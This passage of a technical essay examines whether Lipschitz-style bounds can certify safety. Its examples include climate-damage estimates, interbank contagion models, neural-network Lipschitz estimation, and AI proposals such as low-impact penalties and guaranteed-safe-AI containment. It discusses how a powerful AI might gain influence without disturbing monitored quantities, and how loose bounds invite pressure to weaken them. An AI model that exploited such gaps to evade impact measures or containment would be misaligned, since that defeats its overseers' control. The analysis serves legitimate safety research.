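Comparing different years barely helps, because national temperatures vary mostly for local reasons. If the standard deviation is 0.1 degrees for global temperature and 0.5 degrees for a country's temperature, and local variation is independent of global variation, then global variation accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance in the country's temperature. A regression on national temperature therefore captures only 4 per cent of the missing 17, giving a slope of about 3.7.

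National temperature is therefore a poor aggregate for this harm. Two years with the same national temperature are in the same cell, even if the oceans were hot in one and cool in the other. Bilal and Känzig found that a 1 °C global shock is associated with a fivefold rise in the frequency of extreme heat and about 15 per cent more drought, and local shocks with much smaller changes. They attribute about half of the effect on GDP to heat, drought, wind and heavy rain, but the other half has no measured cause yet.

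### Objections to the larger figure

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that historical data cannot reliably show how large the damage is. In a summary of the paper, Curtin points out that Bilal and Känzig's method treats 0.1 degrees of warming from El Niño the same as 0.1 degrees from greenhouse gases. But El Niño also shifts rainfall around the world, which could harm economies in ways that steady warming would not.

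Bilal and Känzig controlled for an El Niño index and reported that their results changed little. Curtin and Burgess reran the analysis and found that results from the shorter dataset were sensitive to El Niño and to the treatment of long-run trends. They found that the longer dataset gave more robust results, but it omits many of the countries most sensitive to climate. Even a perfect control for El Niño would not show whether a brief natural fluctuation does the same damage as permanent warming.

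In a companion post, Guided Civic Revival's *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Burgess also doubts the high estimates because some of them imply that warming since 1960 produced about 30 per cent of Canada's present affluence, which he finds implausible. He adds that future damage could be worse than the estimates, because past data don't include a collapse of Atlantic currents or metres of sea-level rise.

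Neither of them denies that warming does harm. *The Global Economic Impact of Climate Change* (Hsiang, 2025) reviews evidence on output, health, conflict, food, disasters and migration, and concludes that unmitigated warming will probably have substantial, unequal and negative effects. This is good evidence for the sign of the constant, but we also need its size to bound the harm.

Trade can also make comparisons between countries understate climate damage. Suppose one country warms and loses 5 per cent of its output, while a trading partner stays cool but loses 2 per cent because its customers are poorer. Comparing the two gives a loss of 3 per cent, which understates the first country's loss and misses the second's. Astier, Barrows and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying climate damages when regions trade*, correct for this with a model of world trade and estimate that each degree lowers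 global gross output (total sales, including goods that other firms use up) by 4.6 per cent. In their simulations, the usual comparisons between countries understated the damage, while Bilal and Känzig's global method could overstate or understate it, depending on how much unobserved shocks varied.

The table converts these slopes into limits on warming, for a government that will accept a loss of 5 per cent.

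| Estimate | Loss per degree | Further warming that costs 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies, national temperature | 1–3% | 1.7–5 °C |
| Astier and colleagues, with trade | 4.6% (gross output) | 1.1 °C |
| Bilal and Känzig, lowest | 20% | 0.25 °C |
| Bilal and Känzig, highest | 34% | 0.15 °C |

### One country's data

In April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change", by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They used data from regions within countries to project that climate change would lower world income by 19 per cent by the middle of the century. They projected a loss of 62 per cent for 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, as Retraction Watch (2025) reported.

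Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang traced the difference to Uzbekistan. According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 wrongly used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source, so the Uzbek economy seemed to jump between 1999 and 2000. A regression can attribute such a jump to that year's weather and then apply the resulting slope to the whole world. Correcting the Uzbek data reduced the projected loss in 2100 to 23 per cent, according to Il Bo Live's *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto*.

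Kotz and colleagues corrected the data, dropped growth rates that spanned two sources and added a control for curved trends. They also allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Neighbouring economies tend to rise and fall together, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated economies would.

| Mid-century projection | Original | Revised |
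|---|---|---|
| Median income loss | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual damage | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage relative to the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | 6 times | 5 times |

The median for mid-century changed far less than the critics' figure for 2100, but the two figures are for different dates, and the revision changed the model as well as the data. PIK maintained in *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) that the core findings hold: damage will be substantial, will exceed the cost of cutting emissions, and will fall hardest on poor regions that emitted little.

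Christof Schötz argued in a separate critique that the results lose statistical significance once the uncertainty is calculated properly. He told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved the problem, because distant regions can belong to the same economic zone and a cut-off at 500 kilometres misses the strong correlations between them. Kotz and colleagues replied that correlations decayed with distance. If Schötz is right, even the range of 6 to 31 per cent is too narrow.

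*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility for the oversight and said they would submit a new version for peer review. The institute's page on the original study listed no republished version as of August 2026.

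### Average slopes are not ceilings

None of these coefficients is a Lipschitz constant that a safety case could use, because each is an average slope, not a worst case.

Confidence intervals do not bound the harm to individual countries. Bilal and Känzig's 95 per cent interval of 6 to 22 per cent for the peak effect of a 1 °C shock describes uncertainty about the average effect, and individual countries can do much worse. Astier and colleagues estimate that the warming from 1991 to 2019 lowered national output by 4.7 per cent on average, but by as much as 28 per cent in some countries. The "likely" range of 6 to 31 is not a strict limit either. Climate scientists usually call a range "likely" if it has a probability of at least 66 per cent, so as many as one outcome in three could fall outside it.

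World GDP is also a total, with the same weakness as the mean concentration in the lake. Owen and Schneider, in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, object that a single global slope does not show which places and industries suffer. If world output falls by 1 per cent, every country could have lost 1 per cent of its output, or countries that produce 1 per cent of the total could have lost all of theirs.

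### Three banks and a provable constant

For bank failures, a simple model yields a constant that anyone can prove. Eisenberg and Noe published it in 2001 to work out who gets paid when banks owe money to one another. Each bank has outside assets, such as mortgages and cash, and may have claims on other banks. It pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, and each creditor receives the same fraction of what the bank owes. For every bank,

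payment = the smaller of (total debts) and (outside assets + payments received from other banks).

Each bank's payment can depend on the others', so we have to solve for all the payments together. In the example below, bank A owes money to bank B, which owes money to bank C.

| Bank | Outside assets | Claim on a bank | Debt to a bank | Debt to households | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | – | 50 (to B) | 50 | 10 |
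| B | 60 | 50 (on A) | 50 (to C) | 50 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 50 (on B) | – | 100 | 10 |

Suppose A's mortgages go bad and its outside assets fall by 50, to 60. A owes 100, so it pays 60 per cent of each debt, 30 to B and 30 to households. B now has 60 + 30 = 90 against debts of 100, so it fails too and pays 45 to C and 45 to households. C has 60 + 45 = 105 and pays its debts in full.

Households lose 20 at A and 5 at B, a total of 25. Shareholders lose 10 at A, 10 at B and 5 at C, which is also 25. Together they lose 50, which equals the fall in outside assets.

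This equality holds in any such network. A payment between banks takes from one what it gives to the other, so it cancels out of the total. Everything the banks own outside the network therefore ends up with either households or shareholders:

receipts of households + remaining wealth of shareholders = total outside assets.

When banks' outside assets fall, no bank pays more than before and no shareholder is better off. Since neither households nor shareholders gain, neither group can lose more than the total fall in assets. If assets rise at some banks and fall at others, the same reasoning applies to the rises and then to the falls. Households' losses therefore have a Lipschitz constant of 1 when the distance between two states is the sum of the absolute changes in banks' outside assets.

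The result covers payments that leave the banking system, but payments between banks can change by more than outside assets do. Suppose A owes 90 to B and 10 to households, B owes 90 to A, and only A has outside assets, worth 10. Both banks pay in full. If those assets fall to 9, A pays B less, B then pays A less, and this repeats until A's total payment has dropped from 100 to 90. Households receive 9 instead of 10, so their loss equals the fall in assets, although A's total payment fell by ten times as much.

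A regulator who knows only the system's total outside assets has less information than the theorem uses. If the loss of 50 had hit C instead of A, households would have lost 40 instead of 25. Harm therefore varies within a cell of states with the same total, so it has no modulus of continuity in the total that shrinks to zero. But the total still bounds the upper envelope of harm. If every bank can initially pay, no bank's outside assets rise, and the total falls by D, households lose at most D wherever the loss occurs.

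### When failure itself destroys value

Real bankruptcies bring legal fees, delays and hurried sales. Rogers and Veraart added these costs to the model by letting a failed bank recover only a fraction of its assets. Suppose the fraction is 80 per cent in the three-bank example.

If A loses exactly 10, it has 100 left and pays everyone in full. If it loses 10.01, it fails, and its remaining assets yield just under 80. B receives just under 40, which leaves it slightly short of 100, so it fails and also pays out just under 80. C then receives just under 40 and fails in the same way. The extra loss of 0.01 raises households' losses from 0 to 40.

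No Lipschitz constant can cover that jump. Final losses are now 70, including 60 in bankruptcy costs. Households still cannot lose more than the fall in outside assets plus the largest possible bankruptcy costs. A regulator can also rule out the jump by proving that A will never lose more than 10.

### Bounding contagion without the network

Regulators often lack a complete list of who owes what to whom. In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young (2013) show how much one can prove from three facts about each bank: its size, its leverage (assets relative to net worth) and its financial connectivity (the share of its debts owed to other financial institutions).

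One of their examples has a hub bank linked to four smaller banks. The hub has outside assets of 150 and owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each small bank, so its net worth is 10. Each small bank has a net worth of 5. If the hub loses 80, it can pay only half its debts, so each small bank loses 5, its entire net worth. The hub therefore has to lose more than half its assets before its failure causes any other bank to fail.

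The worst case can be calculated without a map of the network. If the hub lost all 150, it would be 140 short of what it owes. It owes 40 of that 140 to other banks, so they would lose 40 in total. However the hub's debts were divided, its failure alone could not bring down every bank in a group whose combined net worth exceeds 40. That limit would be higher if the hub were larger, more leveraged or more connected to other banks.

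Connectivity also limits how far losses can spread. If no bank owes more than a share β of its debts to other banks, each round of missed payments passes on at most β of the previous one. A first shortfall of s therefore leads to total missed payments of at most

s · (1 + β + β² + …) = s / (1 − β).

For the three banks, β is one half and A's shortfall is 40, so the bound is 80. The actual total is 50, because B's net worth absorbed part of the loss. In the example with two banks that owed each other money, B owed all its debt to A, so β was 1 and this formula gave no bound.

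Glasserman and Young also compare expected losses in a connected system with those in one where they cut every link between banks. They find that the extra losses due to the network are "typically quite modest" for a wide range of shocks. Their example suggests why. Each small bank fails if its outside assets of 50 fall by more than 10 per cent, and the hub fails if its assets fall by more than 7 per cent. A general fall in asset prices of just over 10 per cent would therefore bring down all five banks without contagion.

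They also find that bankruptcy costs have to be quite large to affect expected losses much. This is compatible with the jump from 0 to 40, because an expected loss averages over many shocks, few of which are near the threshold at which a bank fails, whereas a worst-case bound has to include those few.

These modest losses cover only missed payments. Banks can also lose money when doubts about a borrower lower the market value of its debt. Glasserman and Young cite the Basel Committee's estimate that about two thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty credit risk in 2007–2009 came from such markdowns, and a third from defaults. By that estimate, a bound on missed payments alone would have left out most of these losses.

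### Why social constants are rarely known

People change their behaviour when a limit changes. A cap on debts between banks may lead them to lend through firms that the cap does not cover, so a constant estimated before the rule can be wrong afterwards. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Climate estimates have a related problem, because farmers and cities may prepare for permanent warming in ways they would not for unexpected warming that lasts two years. Lemoine, Hausman and Shrader (2025), in *A Guide to Climate Damages*, argue that a method can have at most two of three properties: independence from a particular economic model, relevance to lasting and anticipated global warming, and evidence from something close to an experiment. Astier and colleagues, for instance, give up the first by assuming a model of trade.

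Effects can also feed back into their causes. The Eisenberg–Noe model takes the fall in outside assets as given, but in a crisis banks sell assets to cover their losses, which lowers prices and creates new losses at other banks. If each unit of loss causes another half unit, a first loss of 10 grows to 20. If each unit causes another 0.9, the total is 100. As with harm that adds up over a long run, a small error in the growth factor can therefore cause a large error in the total.

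Past data may also come entirely from one side of a threshold. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* shows that dense links between banks make a system more stable under small shocks but spread large ones. Someone who had seen only small shocks would conclude that more links are always safer.

Experiments could reveal such thresholds, but nobody can run controlled experiments on the global climate or make banks fail at random. Bilal and Känzig's shorter dataset covers 60 years. The effect they estimate takes six years to peak, so the dataset contains only ten separate periods in which to observe it. With so little evidence, unusual events strongly affect the estimates. Curtin reports that removing six of the more than 6,000 observations in an influential 2015 study by Burke and colleagues weakens its estimated effect by about a quarter. The influential observations in such studies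 include the genocide in Rwanda, which happened in a hot year, and Armenia's economic collapse at the end of the Soviet Union, which happened in a cold one.

Even with perfect data, people would disagree about whether to measure harm as lost money or as lost shares of people's incomes. When Kotz and colleagues revised their projection, the median loss fell by about 16 per cent in dollars, but by about 7 per cent when they averaged percentage losses over the world's population. The figures differ because the revision shifted damage towards poorer regions, where a given percentage of income is worth fewer dollars.

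### Whether anyone can specify harm

Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that no formal specification can capture harm completely. The argument uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain one is about whether a state is harmful, and mutual information, which measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that the mutual information is always less than the entropy, so some uncertainty must remain.

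The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes its conclusion, that the truth about harm must contain information the specification lacks. The reason given is that this truth lies outside the system, but a specification can copy something external exactly. If toxicologists define harm to swimmers as swallowing more than 1 microgram of a pollutant, an engineer can write down the same definition.

Young also proposes measuring safety by the ratio of mutual information to entropy, with a lower ratio meaning more danger. This measure is misleading for upper bounds. Suppose 10 per cent of states are harmful. A cautious rule forbids all of them and an equal number of harmless ones, for a ratio of 0.57. Another rule forbids 90 per cent of the harmful states and nothing else, for a ratio of 0.83. The second rule scores higher even though it allows some harm, because false alarms and missed harms both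 lower the ratio.

Young's argument from disagreement is more persuasive. A doctor who can treat either one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries must choose between reducing the worst harm and reducing the total. Neither the instruction to minimise harm, nor more data about the injuries, nor a bound on harm settles that choice.

However, many useful specifications do not require a complete definition of harm. American nuclear regulators, for example, limit the temperature of fuel cladding without defining harm in general. The guaranteed safe AI framework likewise requires only a specification of particular outcomes, and Young grants that formal verification can reduce uncertainty about harm.

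An explicit limit can also satisfy people who define harm differently. Suppose a regulator wants to keep households' losses at or below 20 in the original three-bank model, which has no bankruptcy costs. It can do this by keeping the total fall in outside assets at or below 20. Someone who also counts shareholders' losses can accept the same limit, because households and shareholders together lose exactly what the outside assets lose. The limit doesn't cover jobs lost when a bank stops lending, so someone who counts those too would need another harm function with its own constant.

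## Recognising a bound that says nothing, and tightening it

Once an analyst has a constant, one line of arithmetic shows whether the bound rules anything out. Suppose inspectors measure the harm in the system's present state as h. Let R be the residual, L the Lipschitz constant of the upper envelope and δ the permitted deviation of the aggregates. The worst state in the present cell can be worse than the measured one by up to R, and moving the aggregates by δ can raise the envelope by up to Lδ. Harm therefore never exceeds

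h + R + Lδ.

The bound is vacuous if this sum is no lower than the greatest harm that any admissible state can contain. (An analyst who starts from the envelope instead of a measured h leaves out R, because the envelope already includes it.)

If harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with h and R both zero, L = 50 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. This bound is true but uninformative, because harm on this scale cannot exceed 1.

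Changing the units doesn't make the bound more informative. If the analyst divides all harms by 100, the constant falls to 0.5 and the bound to 0.025, but the greatest possible harm falls to 0.01, so the bound still exceeds it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in functions that certify a controller's stability. Scaling such a function down reduces its constant and its signal together, so the smaller constant reflects only a loss of relative precision.

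The comparison must also use the greatest harm within the admissible class. If a plant's design already limits harm to 0.3, a bound of 0.4 adds nothing. A bound of 0.9 on the original scale passes the test, but few regulators would accept it.

### What a meaningful bound costs

With L = 50, the bound is below 1 only when δ is below 0.02. A regulator who uses this bound to keep harm at or below 0.1 must cap δ at 0.002. If a factory shifts the aggregate in proportion to its output, by 0.05 at full capacity, it can run at no more than 4 per cent of capacity. A residual of 0.05 in the bound would lower that limit to 2 per cent, and a residual of 0.1 would close the factory. If the modulus were instead proportional to the square root of the deviation, and also gave 2.5 at a deviation of 0.05, the cap on δ would be 0.00008 even with no residual, and the factory could run at only 0.16 per cent of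 capacity.

The permitted deviation also has to cover changes that the factory doesn't cause. If weather and meter error together can shift the reading by 0.003, then Lδ is 0.15 even when the factory is idle, so no level of output meets the target.

Long planning horizons make the requirements stricter still. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved an early theorem that comes with its own vacuity test. They studied an agent that plans in a simplified model, where each abstract state stands for a group of real ones. The agent earns between 0 and 1 per step, and a discount factor γ keeps its total reward at or below 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the model merges two states only if, for every action, the best totals achievable after that action differ by at most ε. An agent that follows the simplified model's best policy then loses at most

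2ε/(1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy for the real system. Abel and his co-authors point out that such a bound is meaningless once it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most that anyone could earn. Here that happens at ε = (1 − γ)/2.

For γ = 0.95, totals run up to 20 and the bound becomes meaningless at ε = 0.025, or one part in 800 of the full scale. The bound is therefore useful only if the model merges states whose values agree more closely than that. Guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum requires agreement to within one part in 8,000. For γ = 0.99, the bound becomes meaningless at one part in 20,000.

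An engineer may not know the best achievable totals, since finding them means solving the planning problem. Abel and colleagues therefore also consider merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities. The constant in the bound for this kind of merging grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.95, the bound becomes vacuous at an ε of about 0.0000013. In their simulations, merging nearly identical states still simplified a variety of tasks with limited loss of reward, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a system performs badly.

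### Looseness multiplies along a chain

A safety case often links several steps, such as emissions to concentration, concentration to dose, and dose to illness. The constant for the whole chain is at most the product of the constants for the steps, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If each of the three constants is three times too large, the product is 27 times too large, and the regulator permits only 1/27 of the pollution that the true constants would justify.

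The product can be far too large even when every constant is exact. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example with two steps in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. The first step multiplies its input by 1,000 and replaces negative results with zero. The second does the same with −1,000. Each step has a constant of 1,000, so the product is a million. But the output is always zero, so the chain's true constant is zero.

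Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, describe a small neural network whose output rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the usual product bound gives 2 because it allows for two units being active together, which never happens. Feeding the output back through the network leaves it unchanged, since the function maps every number between 0 and ½ to itself. Yet each repetition doubles the product bound, which reaches about a million after twenty repetitions while the true constant stays at 1.

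### Measuring the looseness in neural networks

Neural networks are useful for measuring how loose a bound is because we know their complete formula, which we don't for a lake. A safety case may also need their Lipschitz constants if the controller or the world model is a network. Each layer of a typical network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds fixed numbers called biases and applies an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference between inputs. ReLU never stretches differences, so the product of the layers' norms is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

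Kuang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which this product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged but can alter the product, and they prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product. Rescaling can also tighten the bound. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, they found a rescaling in 31 seconds that cut the bound from 26.78 to 21.94. A more sophisticated method reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

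Unnecessarily large constants for the activation functions loosen the bound further. Luo and colleagues correct a published constant for the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, from 1 to ¼. For a network with ten sigmoid layers, this correction divides the product by about a million.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that uses the fact that the slope of a typical activation function σ lies between 0 and 1. For σ(3x) − σ(2x), adding the two steepest slopes gives a constant of 5. But neither slope can be negative, so the second term can only offset the first, and the constant is at most 3. LipSDP writes such restrictions as quadratic inequalities and uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, to find the smallest constant it can prove from them.

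LipSDP ignores the biases, which determine where each unit is steep. Kuang and colleagues show how much this can matter when the activation function is a sine. The waves sin(x) and sin(x + π) cancel, so their sum has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but a bound that ignores the shift of π must also cover the case where both waves rise together.

An exact search avoids these errors. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope in any region. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) repeatedly splits the input space and discards any part whose upper limit on the slope is below a slope already found elsewhere. The table gives results for five small networks, some of which use MaxMin, an activation function that sorts pairs of numbers.

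| Training data and activation | Product of norms | LipSDP | Exact constant | Time for exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone, MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 minutes |
| Wine quality, ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Wine quality (larger), MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6 minutes |
| Bike sharing, ReLU | 30,848 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 11 hours |

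The product was 1.3 to 3.4 times the true constant. LipSDP's estimate was nearly exact for one network and almost twice the true constant for another. For the bike-sharing network, its estimate was below the true constant, so it was not a valid upper bound.

None of these networks has more than 50 hidden units, and two other searches had not finished after 12 and 24 hours. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that for ReLU networks with three layers, approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. So unless P equals NP, no efficient method can estimate it to within even a factor of a thousand for every such network. According to *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026), barriers remain even for networks restricted to convex functions.

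### Covering fewer states, or covering them piece by piece

A local Lipschitz constant covers only a chosen region, and it can be smaller and quicker to compute than a global constant, which has to cover the function's steepest point. For the larger wine network with MaxMin, Splittgerber found a global constant of 4.23 in six minutes. With every input restricted to within 0.1 of zero, the constant was 3.32 and the search took five seconds. Within 0.4 of zero, it was 4.12, nearly the global value.

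For larger networks, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes the range of values each unit can receive when the network's inputs stay within the chosen region. This narrows the range of slopes the unit can have, which tightens the bound. As the region shrinks towards a point, the bound approaches the network's slope at that point.

In the example with L = 50, a local constant of 5 for deviations up to 0.05 would reduce the bound from 2.5 to 0.25. Using it requires a further proof that the system stays in that region, because the local constant no longer applies if the aggregate can drift to 0.06. Restricting the operating range requires the same proof and also reduces output. Reactor operators accept both the proof requirement and the lower output when they rely on a peaking factor that holds only for analysed core states.

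Smaller cells also tighten a bound, and more elaborate calculations in each cell can reduce the number of cells needed. In the work on control Lyapunov functions, bounds that used the network's first and second derivatives were much tighter than those that used only its values. Each extra order of derivative multiplies the work per cell by roughly the number of state variables, so for a system with twelve state variables, second-order bounds take about 144 times as much work per cell as the simplest bounds.

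Average smoothness provides no worst-case bound. *Functions with average smoothness* assigns each state a local slope, the steepest slope between it and any other state, and averages these slopes, weighting each state by how often it occurs. By Markov's inequality, if the average is 2, at most 4 per cent of states have a slope of 50 or more. A variant of the average stays finite even when harm jumps. If harm steps from 0 to 1 halfway along a range of length 1, the share of states with a local slope of at least t is 2/t, however large t is. But these shares hold only for the state frequencies used to calculate them, and an optimising system can change those frequencies.

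### Building the system to have a small constant

Engineers who train a network can choose its Lipschitz constant in advance. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) enforce a chosen limit throughout training, and note that the fit generally gets worse as the limit shrinks. Kuang and colleagues measured this effect on handwritten digits. With their method, lowering the limit from 100 to 10 made the training error about 65,000 times larger, but the error had been minute to begin with. Every method they tested classified between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent of new digits correctly at every limit, so a user would notice almost no difference.

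Limiting the product during training also makes it a tighter bound. A large network has many weight settings that compute nearly the same function, so training can move to one with a smaller product.

Limiting the product of layer norms restricts the network more on other tasks. Splittgerber recounts a proof that no ReLU network with a product below 2 can learn the absolute value function, whose true Lipschitz constant is only 1. Shi and colleagues correct the product for pairs of units that can't be active together, and penalise the corrected product during training. They prove that the expected Lipschitz constant then stays bounded as the network gets deeper, with nearly the best possible accuracy. But their theorem requires the target function to have more than d/2 + 1 degrees of smoothness, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs that means more than six, which excludes any harm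 with a sharp threshold.

A small Lipschitz constant in a learned model of a lake limits how sharply the model's predictions can change, but it has no effect on the lake itself. If the real dose jumps, the model will miss the jump. Tightening the bound reduces real harm only when the network is part of the system, as a controller is, or when engineers change the physical plant. In the two-room example, stronger fans halved the difference between the rooms and therefore halved the residual.

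### Staying close to tested behaviour

Another repair avoids constants for the outside world. Suppose testers find that a system's expected harm per run is at most 0.01 on the 0–1 scale. About 300 harmless runs would support that with 95 per cent confidence. Let D be the total variation distance between the behaviour of the tested system and its replacement over a whole run. Since harm lies between 0 and 1, replacing the system can raise expected harm by at most D. If D is 0.02, the replacement's expected harm is at most 0.03.

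The same inequality limits the benefit of the replacement, which can be at most 0.02 more useful than the tested system if usefulness also lies between 0 and 1. Small differences also accumulate over a run. If the two systems' choices differ by at most 0.0001 in total variation at each of 1,000 steps, D can reach about 0.1. At 0.001 per step, D can reach 0.63, because the probability that the two systems agree at every step may be only 0.999^1000, or 0.37. At 0.01 per step, D can exceed 0.999, and adding the tested system's 0.01 takes the bound above 1, which makes it vacuous. The argument also assumes that the environment in use matches the environment in the tests.

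### Would a billion aggregates be enough?

Adding aggregates is a direct way to reduce the residual, and Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, took the idea to an extreme. They wanted a powerful AI to pursue a goal without changing the world in any important way. It would maximise u − μR, where u measures success at the goal, R is a penalty for impact (not the residual here) and μ sets the penalty's weight. To define impact, they would describe the world by millions or billions of quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of nights at the South Pole and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values form a cell. The penalty compares each cell's probability if the AI is switched on with its probability if the AI stays off.

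The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities, even if none of them measures harm, and that each added quantity makes evasion harder.

Adding an aggregate can only split cells, so it never increases the residual. But it reduces the residual only if it separates the pairs of states whose harms differ most, so one well-chosen, precise aggregate can reduce the residual more than hundreds of others. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms, gas levels lie between 0 and 1, and harm is the highest level. Exact meters in 999 rooms leave the residual at 1, because if they all read 0, the last room may still be at 0 or at 1. Adding an exact meter for the average of the whole building removes the residual, since the last level follows by subtraction. But if that meter can be wrong by 0.001, the error in the last room can be as large as 1, so the residual can be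 1 again.

A vial of engineered virus in a freezer does not change today's air pressure in Dhaka or today's Shanghai index. The proposal could still penalise it, because the penalty covers predicted effects and a pandemic would eventually move share prices. That is plausible for catastrophes, but the effect of poisoning one household would be too small to distinguish from noise. A bound would require a proof that every admissible catastrophe moves at least one quantity by more than its permitted amount. Armstrong and Levinstein do not offer such a proof. They write that the region the AI may move in "hopefully should reside wholly within the safe zone".

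The formula they suggest for R also gets worse as the number of variables grows, because it takes the largest difference in the probability of any single cell. With billions of variables, every exact combination of values is extremely improbable. Suppose the futures with the AI are spread evenly over 10¹⁰⁰ cells, and the futures without it are spread evenly over 10¹⁰⁰ entirely different cells. R is then only 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even though the AI has completely changed the distribution of futures.

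Total variation would correctly give 1 in that case, but it would also penalise trivial effects. If the AI shifts each of a billion independent variables by a ten-thousandth of its standard deviation, the combined shift is about 3.2 standard deviations, and the total variation distance is about 0.89. A longer list thus makes harmless activity look like a large impact. (They mention that "softer" versions of their formula could work, without specifying one.)

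Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that getting useful work from such a system is difficult. One could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI acts. But they warn that even after a million steps with no action, the next reduction might skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. There may be no safe range, since news of the AI's success could by itself affect economic policy and the development of other AI systems. They therefore consider exempting particular outputs from the penalty, but the penalty then gives no protection against harm from those outputs.

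### Does a loose bound fail safely?

In reply to the charge that guarantees about a continuous world will be too loose, Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, says that a computer can calculate a sound bound in finite time even for a model with infinitely many states. If the bound is too loose to justify confidence in a proposed policy, the policy stays in containment, and the project fails by producing nothing useful rather than by causing a disaster. Dalrymple doesn't expect existing verification methods to scale well, and wants powerful AI to help search for better proofs.

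This is logically correct, since a sound bound of 2.5 can't be used to justify any action. But blocking a system is harmless only if the alternative is safe. If a hospital rejects a better dosing controller because its bound is loose, the old controller's errors continue.

The reply also depends on people obeying the bound. In the running example, with harm limited to 0.1 and a deviation of 0.05, the system would pass if L were 2 instead of 50. A company that has spent years on the system knows this, and it can propose a narrower admissible class, replace the steepest slope with the 99th percentile, or point out that no past record shows a slope above 2. Experience may seem to support the company's case. The quadcopter with a guaranteed success rate of 0.3 per cent on the zigzag course succeeded in 44 per cent of flights, and people who often see blocked systems perform well will start to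 treat the constant as a formality. The pressure to lower L is stronger if competitors deploy without any proof.

A constant can sometimes be lowered without weakening the guarantee, as when the exact search nearly halved LipSDP's constant for one of the abalone networks. To separate such improvements from concessions, a regulator can fix the admissible class and the method before anyone calculates which constant would pass, and accept a lower constant later only with a new proof or new evidence about the system.

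If the Lipschitz constant used in a bound is too low, the guarantee fails completely, because the bound permits harm it was meant to rule out. The 2019 LipSDP paper, for example, offered three versions of its method, and Pauli and colleagues showed that the most accurate one was incorrect. Their counterexample is a network with two hidden units that approximates a cosine. Its true constant is about 1, but the faulty version would certify any constant above zero. The error was in an inequality about pairs of units that fails for some inputs. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a corrected version that leaves out those pairs.

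The original software still contained the faulty version when Splittgerber ran it, and it produced 5,895 for the bike-sharing network. If a rule let the output change by at most 1, an operator who trusted that figure would allow the input to change by up to 1/5,895. With the true constant of 10,802, the output could then change by as much as 1.83.

The search for tighter bounds makes such errors more likely to reach a safety case, because an analyst who tries several methods will naturally keep the smallest result, and an invalid method is the most likely to produce it. Sampling slopes can quickly catch some of these mistakes, since the slope at any point is a lower limit on the constant. For the smaller wine network, the faulty version gave 1.30. Splittgerber's program sampled the network's slopes and found one of 1.677 in under three seconds, which rules out 1.30.

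Rounding can also make a correct method give a wrong result. Xu and Sivaranjani note that optimisation software may return an answer that violates the constraints it was given, so their program checks each result and switches to a simple formula when the check fails. A computer-checked proof would have exposed the false inequality in LipSDP, but it would not expose a false assumption about how a lake mixes.

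### A reviewer's checklist

1. Recalculate h + R + Lδ in the original units of harm. Compare it with the greatest harm that the admissible class allows and with the harm that the rule accepts.
2. Find out whether L describes harm itself or only the upper envelope, and for which states it holds.
3. If the safety case puts the residual at zero, look for two admissible states with the same aggregates and different harm.
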